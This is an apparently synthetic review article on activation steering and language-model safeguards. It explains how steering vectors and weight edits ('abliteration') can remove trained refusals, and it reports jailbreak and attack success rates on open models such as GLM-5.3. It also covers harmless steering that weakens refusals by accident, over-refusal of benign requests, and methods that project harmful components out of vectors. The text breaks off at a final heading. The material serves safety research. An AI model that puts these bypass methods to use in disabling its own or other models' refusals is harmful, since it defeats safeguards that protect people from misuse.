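# Activation steering and model safeguards: misuse, accidental harm and proposed disclosure norms

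## What activation steering changes, and what counts as a safeguard

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the values it computes internally while it produces text. It needs no retraining, and the model returns to its original behavior when the steering stops. Researchers use it to adjust traits such as tone, truthfulness and flattery, and to find out what a model's internal values represent. It can also change a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, so some people who publish steering methods now attach warnings to them.

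### How steering works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation and passes its result to the next. Training fixes the numbers that define these calculations, called weights or parameters. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, so it varies with the text.

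Many traits of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so that moving an activation along one direction makes the output more formal, say, or more cheerful. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It need not hold everywhere for steering to work: Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rely only on the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful. Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activation:

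h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h' is the steered activation that the rest of the model uses. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the open-source steering toolkit EasySteer, give the rule in this form.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the second one tracked formality. The formality direction would then be v = (0, 1). If h = (2, 1) and α = 3, then h' = (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 4). The first number does not change, and the second rises from 1 to 4. The later layers compute from (2, 4), which makes formal words more likely.

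Real activations are much longer, and a trait is usually spread across the whole list instead of being stored in one slot. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation. When Morise added the vector at a single token, the effect continued through the later layers in an orderly way but hardly reached the next token. To maintain a trait, the software has to keep adding the vector as the text grows.

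A common way to get v is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as formal and informal letters, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to take a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits activations into many parts, called features, some of which people can label.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used SAE features to steer a model between formal and informal language. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that used the same word literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a burning city and for a good film. They found ten features that distinguished the slang uses in all three languages, averaged them into one vector, and added it to the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Positive α made the text casual and negative α made it formal. Given the words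 "In my opinion, the movie was", the model continued with loose enthusiasm when α was positive and measured explanation when it was negative.

The vector also worked in six languages that were not used to find it, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. In these languages, the average formality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. The effect is real but less clean than the toy example suggests. Most of the change was on the informal side, and about one completion in ten switched to another language, usually English. A second language model assigned the scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

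Formality is also one of the easier traits to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) ranks formal and informal tone among the ten most steerable style traits in both models it covers, with rhyme and screenplay format near the bottom. Traits that affect a whole text are easier to steer than traits that matter only at particular points in it.

Stronger steering increases the trait only up to a point. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength, α, and measured the model's leaning towards the trait and its ability to answer the task coherently. The leaning grew roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off. Coherence was best near α = 0 and declined in both directions. Their explanation is that training leaves activations in a limited region, and strong steering moves them to places where the later layers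 no longer decode them reliably.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and lasting edits

Ostermann and colleagues compare steering with two common ways of adapting a model. Prompting changes the input, while fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights. Steering changes the activations without changing the input or the weights. IBM's toolkit, described in *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), follows much the same division and adds control over the output, meaning the step at which software picks words from the model's predictions.

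Anyone with a chat window can write a prompt, but steering requires access to the model's activations. To get that access, a person has to either run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) or use hosted steering, a service that lets customers steer a model on the provider's machines.

Steering can be more or less effective than instruction, depending on the behaviour sought. Morise tried both methods to make Gemma ask particular kinds of question about a topic. The instruction produced questions about the scope of a claim about a quarter of the time, while the best steering vector did so more than nine times in ten. For questions about criteria, the instruction succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time and steering 80 per cent.

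Fine-tuning requires training examples and computing power, and its changes are stored in the model's weights. Ostermann and colleagues consider it hard to reverse and note that it can damage skills it was not meant to change. Steering, by contrast, can be undone by no longer adding the vector.

Steering a model can have the same effect as editing its weights. Many steps inside a model have the form Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a grid of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, so the result becomes Wh + b + αv. *Why Steering Works* points out that this is the same as replacing b with b + αv. Someone who can edit the model file can therefore store the steering vector in it and get the same behaviour without steering software. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends the link to other changes in the weights, but the match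 is approximate and may fail when the changes are large. In that paper's tests, trained changes to activations came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters.

Temporary steering changes the behaviour of one running copy of a model, so it affects only the people using that copy. A lasting edit is saved in the model file and also affects people who download that file later, who may not know it was altered. When such an edit disables a model's trained refusals, people often call it abliteration.

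### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping to cause harm. Developers rarely depend on just one. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers use safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards so that the failure of one does less damage.

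Developers can do some of this work before the model exists, by filtering hazardous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. Filtering has sharply reduced what some models know about topics linked to biological weapons. One team did this with less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, but discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, did not work. The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole technical field, but not when it targets a tendency such as toxic language. Where filtering has succeeded, steering should do little to undo it. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts which learned behaviours a model shows, and adding one seems unlikely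 to supply a body of knowledge that the model never acquired.

Developers also use examples and human feedback to train the model to refuse certain requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the weights but takes effect through activations on each request, so steering can act on it directly. Ostermann and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small set of directions in the activations controlled whether a model refused. They also warn that steering could circumvent or conflict with safety training, and they consider the interaction between the two poorly understood.

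Input and output filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user. Steering the main model doesn't change the filters' calculations, and an output filter still checks whatever the steered model writes. But a filter protects only where someone runs it. Casper and colleagues call filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself. Such a person can run the model without a filter, so they don't need steering to get around it.

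Account checks and monitoring are part of the hosting service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ask who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than three million a month.

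Steering directly affects trained refusals but hardly affects the other layers. How much that matters depends on where the model runs. A customer who steers a hosted model still faces any filters, account checks and monitoring the provider uses. On a downloaded model, trained refusals and filtered training data may be the only safeguards left, and steering can weaken the refusals.

### Dual use and the reversed sign

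A method, tool or finding is dual-use if people can use it for either beneficial or harmful purposes. In export law, the term refers to goods with both civilian and military applications. AI researchers use it more loosely, for almost anything that helps both defenders and attackers.

With steering, the two uses can differ by a minus sign. In the formality example, setting α to −3 gives (2, 1) − 3 × (0, 1), or (2, −2), and the text becomes less formal instead of more. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives v, and reversing the subtraction gives −v. The arithmetic doesn't determine which direction is good. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate their toolkit with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. They apply it with a negative multiplier to get a more balanced answer. A positive multiplier should make the model more sycophantic.

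Morise includes a vector that moves a model towards harmless answers. The vector improved the model's responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get past trained refusals. The ethics section cautions that a direction which improves safety "can be applied with the opposite sign" and may increase unsafe behaviour. The paper does not measure this effect, but it follows from how the method works, so anyone who publishes a vector to strengthen a safeguard could also be giving others a way to weaken it. Morise proposes adding further safeguards that check the model's finished text.

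Steering is exactly symmetric in the formula, but only approximately so in the model's behaviour. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which a vector built from calm and stormy passages was used to steer continuations of *Typhoon*. Across 4,480 short continuations, steering from calm to storm was easy, but steering back to calm was harder.

Steering vectors sometimes have the wrong sign. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that were very good at detecting a trait in text but reliably reduced that trait when added. They found such vectors in all three models they studied and across five traits. Earlier work they cite had found a milder problem, in which a vector had the opposite effect on 3 to 50 per cent of inputs and worked as intended on the rest. Torop and colleagues devised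 a test that identifies inverted vectors from their effect on later layers, without generating text. Using the test to decide when to flip the sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

This is a small obstacle to misuse, because trying both signs takes almost no effort. It may be a bigger problem for people with good intentions. A developer who picks a vector because it detects truthful text, and adds it without checking the model's output, could end up with a less truthful model.

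## Deliberate circumvention: who can do it, and what it does and does not remove

Circumvention means intentionally making a model answer requests that its safeguards were meant to block. It excludes weakening a safeguard by accident, as when a developer adds a vector with the wrong sign and later finds that the model refuses less. It also excludes deliberately stopping a model from refusing harmless questions, because the safeguards were never meant to block those.

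*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmless question that a model might refuse: "how do I kill a Python process?" The question is about stopping a computer program, but it looks like one about killing a person. Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals of requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as if it were human. Getting past either kind of refusal isn't circumvention.

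The definition covers any method, from a cleverly worded prompt to an edited model file. It also covers people who have permission and a good reason.

### Whether refusal is a single direction

Much of the interest in using steering to bypass refusals goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in the activations.

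Later researchers dispute the word "single". Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and found several directions that each controlled refusal. They also found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. If b₁ and b₂ are two directions at the edges of a cone, then every mixture

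r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0 and not both 0,

lies in the cone and controls refusal too. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal instead of towards it. Some of their cones need more than two such directions to describe them.

Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a change along one direction must leave the other unaffected through later layers. They found several refusal directions that passed and concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

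Joad and colleagues' results were more mixed. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet when they steered Gemma towards refusal at the strength they report, it refused at least 92 per cent of the requests it should have refused and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. The wording of the refusals varied more. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another produced terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of SAE features that all the refusals share, plus specialised features that affect style and subject.

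Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing for safety reasons, but they still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete or impossible, or that treated the model as a person.

Some evidence also suggests that refusal responds to different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether a model's refusals draw on the same internal representation as its moral judgements. In the open model OLMo-3, refusals responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what influenced them lay outside the moral representation. Llama's refusals drew on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear. OpenAI's gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that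 reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply. The main causal test used only OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of requests, so the differences between model families are tentative.

Whether refusal has one direction or several matters little to someone who wants to get around it, because these experiments show that fairly simple changes to the activations can suppress much of it. The question matters more to a developer trying to protect refusals, since guarding one direction may leave others exposed. It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest open models. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, and Arditi and colleagues tested models only up to 72 billion. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company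 DeepLearning.AI.

### Three kinds of access

A person who uses a model through a chat window or an ordinary API (an interface for sending requests from software) can't steer it, because the activations stay on the provider's machines. They can still try to use prompts to get around the model's trained refusals, but those refusals are intact and the provider's filters and monitoring still apply. Some providers also check customers before giving them access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

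With hosted steering, the customer can change activations only in the ways the provider allows. A cautious provider could offer a fixed list of traits, limit the steering strength and leave out directions that it knows affect refusal. If the provider accepts any vector, the customer can target refusal directly, and the trained refusals may fail much as they would on a downloaded copy. The other safeguards still apply, and the provider can record the steering settings as well as the text. A restricted list gives only partial protection, because a customer who steers an apparently unrelated trait may weaken refusals without meaning to.

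Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can steer it in any direction and at any strength, and can save the result as a lasting edit, without a provider monitoring them. GLM-5.3 is a useful example because Z.ai added safeguards to it. Baptista and Chen (2026) report that the company had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the model itself, and critics cited by Baptista and Chen say that the safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download the model. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The delay gave those partners earlier access than the public, but it couldn't restrict anyone after the release.

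The trained refusals don't seem to have been a strong barrier either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

This assessment comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was less severe about the previous version, describing its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". More elaborate attacks on Claude might also succeed where simple ones failed. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by rivalry alone, and we would expect one from the difference in access.

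The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the quality of the safeguards and how much from who controls them. Z.ai could probably train its next model to resist simple attacks better. That would help against people who only write prompts, but anyone with the weights could still steer or edit the model. Where simple techniques already work most of the time, an attacker has little need for more sophisticated ones.

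### What refusal removal leaves in place

Removing a model's refusals gives it no new knowledge or skill. If a small model can't write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), it will try and fail once its refusals are removed. The same change is more dangerous in GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say can build complete exploits without human help. They add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

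The danger therefore grows as open models become more capable. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. On longer simulated attacks it was comparable to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6. If the lag stays this short, people will be able to download models that match the best closed models less than a year after those are released, and use them without filters or account checks.

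Removing the refusal direction has some side effects on a model's abilities, though they seem small. Wollschläger and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues found little change on most standard tests, except for TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested themselves, TruthfulQA scores fell by between 3.0 and 8.3 points. Someone who removes refusals this way may get a model that is a little less truthful as well as more compliant.

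Removing the refusal direction can also leave intact a model's ability to tell right from wrong, at least as tests measure it. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from OLMo-3, the refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25 per cent to zero, while the score for moral judgement barely changed, at 0.73 against 0.75. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also supports a separation between refusing a request and judging it harmful. Steering along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

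A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A monitoring program could detect that representation, if one is running. For the same reason, a good score on a test of moral judgement is poor evidence that a model's refusals are intact.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company's security team asks a model to attack the company's own software, so that the team can fix the flaws before anyone else finds them. The model refuses, and the team finds a way round the refusal. Whether this is circumvention depends on the safeguard's purpose. Z.ai told reporters that its protections were meant to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work, including authorised security testing. By that standard, the refusal was a mistake, and the team corrected it rather than circumventing the safeguard.

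The team's request and an attacker's may have identical wording, and the text doesn't show who owns the software. If the team disables the refusal on a downloaded copy of the model, that copy will also help with attacks on other people's systems, which the safeguard was certainly meant to block. The team has then circumvented the safeguard, even if no team member ever asks for such help.

A provider can handle this better by checking who the customer is and then relaxing the model itself, so that users who stay within the new limits aren't circumventing anything. OpenAI took the second step in June 2026, when it made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

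The same team might instead test the company's own chatbot by trying to make it produce forbidden answers. This is circumvention, since the team wants the answers the safeguard should prevent, but it is also sensible, and the company has authorised it.

Doctors using a medical service need to ask which doses of a drug are dangerous, and a model that refuses these questions as harmful is of little use to them. Reducing such refusals is legitimate if the change doesn't affect other refusals. But Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction brought needless refusals close to zero and also made refusals of harmful requests collapse. They conclude that linear interventions of this sort "are not suitable as principled safety mechanisms".

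More precise methods may do better. Wang and colleagues designed theirs specifically for false refusals, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that a better-chosen direction let a model refuse more harmful requests for the same number of needless refusals. A medical service that used a crude method without checking would have weakened its safeguards by accident. If it measured the damage and went ahead anyway, the weakening would no longer be accidental, even if the service did not want the model to answer harmful requests, because it would have knowingly accepted that result. Intention is the weakest part of the definition here, and it may be more useful to ask whether the service tested the modified model on requests it should still refuse.

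An evaluator who wants to measure a model's full capability has good reason to remove its refusals. Refused tasks count as failures, so the score understates what a determined user could get from the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because that user can remove the refusals too. Removing them for an evaluation is deliberate circumvention, since it makes the model answer requests its safeguards were meant to block. The same is true of many of the experiments that established how refusal works. The risk depends largely on what happens to the modified model and its answers afterwards. If the evaluator keeps both private and publishes only the scores, other people get a better estimate of the danger without access to the modified model.

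## How harmless steering can weaken refusals by accident

Experiments since late 2025 show that steering a model towards a friendlier tone or a tidier format often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. This happens even when the vector comes from harmless text and isn't aimed at refusal, so a developer has no obvious reason to expect it. The effect ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than fifty points, depending on the model, the vector, the steering strength and the wording of the harmful request.

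### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 random directions for each model, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but steering made them comply 1 to 13 per cent of the time, according to the paper's February 2026 version.

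Random directions are a good baseline for the vectors people use in practice. To study such vectors, Korznikov and colleagues tested steering with 1,000 SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, most of them with labels unrelated to harm. Under the same conditions, the features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did. Across all features and requests, the model complied 4.6 per cent of the time.

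That average hides a lot. Suppose every feature had a 4.6 per cent chance of success on each request, independently of the others. The chance of failing on all 100 requests would be

(1 − 0.046)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009,

so about 99 per cent of features, or 991 in 1,000, would succeed at least once. Korznikov and colleagues found 817. That number sounds alarming, but it is lower than an evenly spread risk would produce. On the same assumption, about 490 features would succeed five times or more, and the actual count was 353. Meanwhile the most harmful feature succeeded on 35 requests, which would practically never happen if all features were alike. So nearly a fifth of the features never broke a refusal in this test, while a few did so on a quarter of the requests or more. Differences between requests can't explain the shortfall. If some requests were easier than others but all features were equally potent,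 the expected number would be above 991.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave a range of 2 to 27 per cent for random directions. Two differences probably account for much of the change. The 27 per cent figure matches one model's result on its worst category of request, and that model's average over all requests was 17 per cent. The later experiments also seem to have steered at a different depth in the model and at roughly a third of the earlier strength, relative to the usual size of the activations. The lower range is the better guide to ordinary use.

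An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and it counted incoherent text as safe. When people checked 100 answers that the judge had marked as harmful, they agreed on 94. Correcting for the other six would lower the rate from 4.6 per cent to about 4.3. The check did not cover harmful answers that the judge missed, so the true rate could also be higher.

### Why screening features is difficult

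Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that broke refusals in one category of harm, such as fraud, was mostly no more likely than an average feature to break them in other categories. They conclude that thorough screening is "practically infeasible", since a provider of hosted steering that wanted to remove the dangerous features would have to test every feature on a huge and growing set of requests.

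A provider can catch the most harmful features by testing each one on ten harmful requests picked at random from a set of 100, but many moderately harmful features will pass. If steering with a feature makes the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests, the test will miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. The miss rate rises to 58 per cent for a feature that makes the model comply with five. The provider also can't predict a feature's effect on refusals from its harmless label.

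Korznikov and colleagues also tested one feature on a real service, a public API from the interpretability company Goodfire that let customers steer Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting labelled features. They chose a feature that had done well in their earlier tests and whose label suggested only control over writing style. At the service's default settings, the steered model answered harmful requests. Sometimes it began with a disclaimer or presented the answer as fiction, so a test that only looked for refusal phrases could have scored these answers as safe.

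The paper shows five such requests but gives no success rate, and the researchers picked a feature they already knew to be harmful. The case therefore proves that a customer could weaken refusals through an ordinary control on a hosted service, but not how often customers did so by accident. It also provides little evidence about services that run output filters.

### Usefulness at the expense of safety

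*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two steering vectors that a developer might well deploy. One makes the model more willing to answer, which reduces needless refusals. The other makes it write answers in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The researchers built both vectors from harmless examples and applied them to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the original Gemma-7B.

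Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent in Gemma, from 9 to 6 in Llama-2 and from 2 to 0 in Llama-3. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent in Gemma, from 61 to 74 in Llama-2 and from 63 to 69 in Llama-3.

Xiong and colleagues tested the steered models on 400 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share that a model answers instead of refusing. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent. This harm outweighs the possible benefit, because Llama-3 had refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests before steering. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

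The first of these results is less surprising than it looks, because the compliance vector is in effect a refusal direction with the sign reversed. Xiong and colleagues learned it from harmless text by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. The JSON result is more troubling, because there is no obvious reason why steering toward a data format would change which requests the model refuses.

Harmless steering may weaken refusals by changing how answers begin. A refusal usually starts with an apology or a statement that the model can't help, and each later word depends on the ones before it. A JSON answer starts with a bracket instead, which may make the model more likely to continue with an answer than a refusal. Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token and found the largest differences at the start of the answer, especially for harmful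 requests. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Steering also made existing attacks more effective. One automated program, which rewrites harmful requests until the model complies, succeeded 77 per cent of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 95 per cent with the compliance vector and about 89 per cent with the JSON vector. Two other attack programs also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests. One program's success rate rose from 10 to 14 per cent with JSON steering, a difference of two requests.

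The measured size of the JSON effect also depends on which automated judge is used. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-3's refusal rate before steering was 25 per cent according to one judge and 86 per cent according to another. By the second judge's scores, JSON steering reduced refusals by only 3 to 5 percentage points in the three models, while compliance steering cut Llama-3's refusal rate to 30 per cent. The harm from compliance steering seems well established for these models. The harm from JSON steering is probably real but may be modest when nobody is attacking. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *Steering Externalities*, according to the abstract of its ICML 2026 version, extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

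### Steering that strengthens refusals

Harmless steering can also make a model refuse more. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness to experience and sycophancy by comparing activations for opposite answers to multiple-choice questions. They then measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, with and without simple templates for getting round refusals.

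On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With the templates, the rate changed much more, rising by as much as 57 points or falling by as much as 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems surprisingly lowered it.

Steering that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model less useful. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse more harmful requests, but it also sharply increased their refusals of harmless ones. The self-awareness vector made the models more helpful on harmless requests but easier to attack. A developer who tested only harmless requests would prefer the self-awareness vector and miss the increase in successful attacks.

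### Why it happens

Li and colleagues think that steering vectors change refusals because they partly overlap with the refusal direction. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

Here v is the steering vector, r is the refusal direction, v · r is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖v‖ and ‖r‖ are their lengths. The result ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). If the result is negative, adding v should push the model away from refusal.

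In five of the six models, this one number accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation between vectors in their effect on attack success. In the largest model, Qwen 32B, attack success was about 19 points lower per unit of steering strength for each 0.1 increase in similarity. The difference was less than 4 points in Llama-2-7B, and the smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 SAE features that broke the most refusals with Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction and found almost no overlap. The average similarity was 0.027. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of that model's activations, typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The researchers concluded that the features must disrupt refusals in some more complicated way.

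These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different vectors and requests. Li and colleagues used vectors for human traits, some of which pointed towards refusal and some away from it. Korznikov and colleagues compared only their most harmful features with the refusal direction, and all of them were nearly at right angles to it. This shows that a feature can do harm without overlapping with the refusal direction, but not what a feature with more overlap would do. Li and colleagues also got their strongest correlations with an attack template, which may leave a model so close to complying that a small push determines whether it complies, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used plain requests that the unsteered models always refused.

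The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The published statistics imply that each regression used only about nine vectors. Overlap accounts for most of the difference between vectors, but this does not show that it causes most of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models, and by 11 per cent in Qwen 3B. If overlap were the whole cause, the change should have disappeared.

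Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found, or that later layers recreate the part that was removed. Li and colleagues' conference abstract accordingly refers to a refusal "subspace", meaning a set of directions. On this view, the standard refusal direction is a good indicator that steering will weaken refusals, but it accounts for only part of the effect.

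If overlap alone were responsible, reversing a harmful vector should strengthen refusals. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found roughly this on average in two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, strong steering in either direction could weaken refusals. Under one type of attack, a vector for power-seeking raised attack success by about 21 points whichever sign they used. General disruption can explain this result where overlap can't, because pushing the activations far enough in any direction may interfere with whatever produces refusals.

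Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which Korznikov and colleagues found harmful features without overlap. Most plausibly, both mechanisms exist and their relative contributions vary between models. Overlap seems to matter a great deal for trait vectors in the larger Qwen models, but it can hardly explain the effects of random directions in any model.

A decisive test would use random directions, SAE features and trait vectors on the same models, with the same requests and steering strengths. Researchers would measure each vector's overlap with several refusal directions where they add the vector and again in later layers, because a vector that starts at right angles to refusal may overlap with it later. They would then reverse each vector and, separately, remove its refusal-related part. As a control, they would remove an unrelated part of the same size. If overlap is the cause, reversing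 the vector should reverse the effect, and removing the refusal-related part should eliminate it, while removing the unrelated part should not. If general disruption is the cause, refusals should weaken in all three cases, and more so as the steering strength grows.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If part of a vector weakens refusals, the obvious remedy is to remove that part and keep the rest. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is

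v′ = v − (v · r) r

Suppose the first number in a two-number activation tracks conciseness and the second tracks refusal, so the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). Adding the conciseness vector v = (3, −1) shortens answers but also weakens refusal. Since v · r = −1, removing v's component along r gives v′ = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0), which does not affect refusal.

In practice nobody knows exactly which direction to remove. Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimisation program find it. The program starts with a random direction, subtracts it from the steering vector and checks three things. On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to begin with words of refusal as the unsteered one. On prompts about the intended trait, it should behave much as it did with the original vector. On harmless requests, it should not refuse more. The program adjusts the direction and repeats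 the process, looking for the smallest loss of safety that satisfies the other two conditions:

minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_refusal ≤ ε₂

The three L terms measure lost refusals of harmful requests, lost steering effect and added refusals of harmless requests. The two ε terms set the most that is acceptable for each of the last two.

Li and Kasneci tested the result with vectors for three traits and seven ways of presenting harmful requests, some of which the program had not seen. The average attack success rates were:

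| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped noticeably only in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction brought all three models back to about their original safety or better, and on average they kept 88 to 113 per cent of the intended change in behaviour. Refusals of harmless requests rose little, by about 4 points at worst on deliberately borderline questions. The second and third conditions were essential to keeping that increase small. When Li and Kasneci dropped both in one experiment, attack success fell slightly further, but needless refusals rose by 50 points.

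The method also worked on a vector for shortening Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Compared with the unsteered model, the original vector raised average attack success by 8 points, and the corrected one lowered it by 12 points. This is good evidence that even a formatting vector can contain a removable part that affects safety.

One practical drawback is that each vector needs its own correction, because the learned directions for different traits are similar but not identical. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions from three traits and applied the result to a sycophancy vector, it removed only about half of the added risk. Finding a direction took 90 minutes to two hours on one data-centre chip, which is practical for a developer with a handful of vectors but much less so for a service with thousands of features that customers can combine. The experiments also covered only models with up to 14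 billion parameters.

### Adding safety examples

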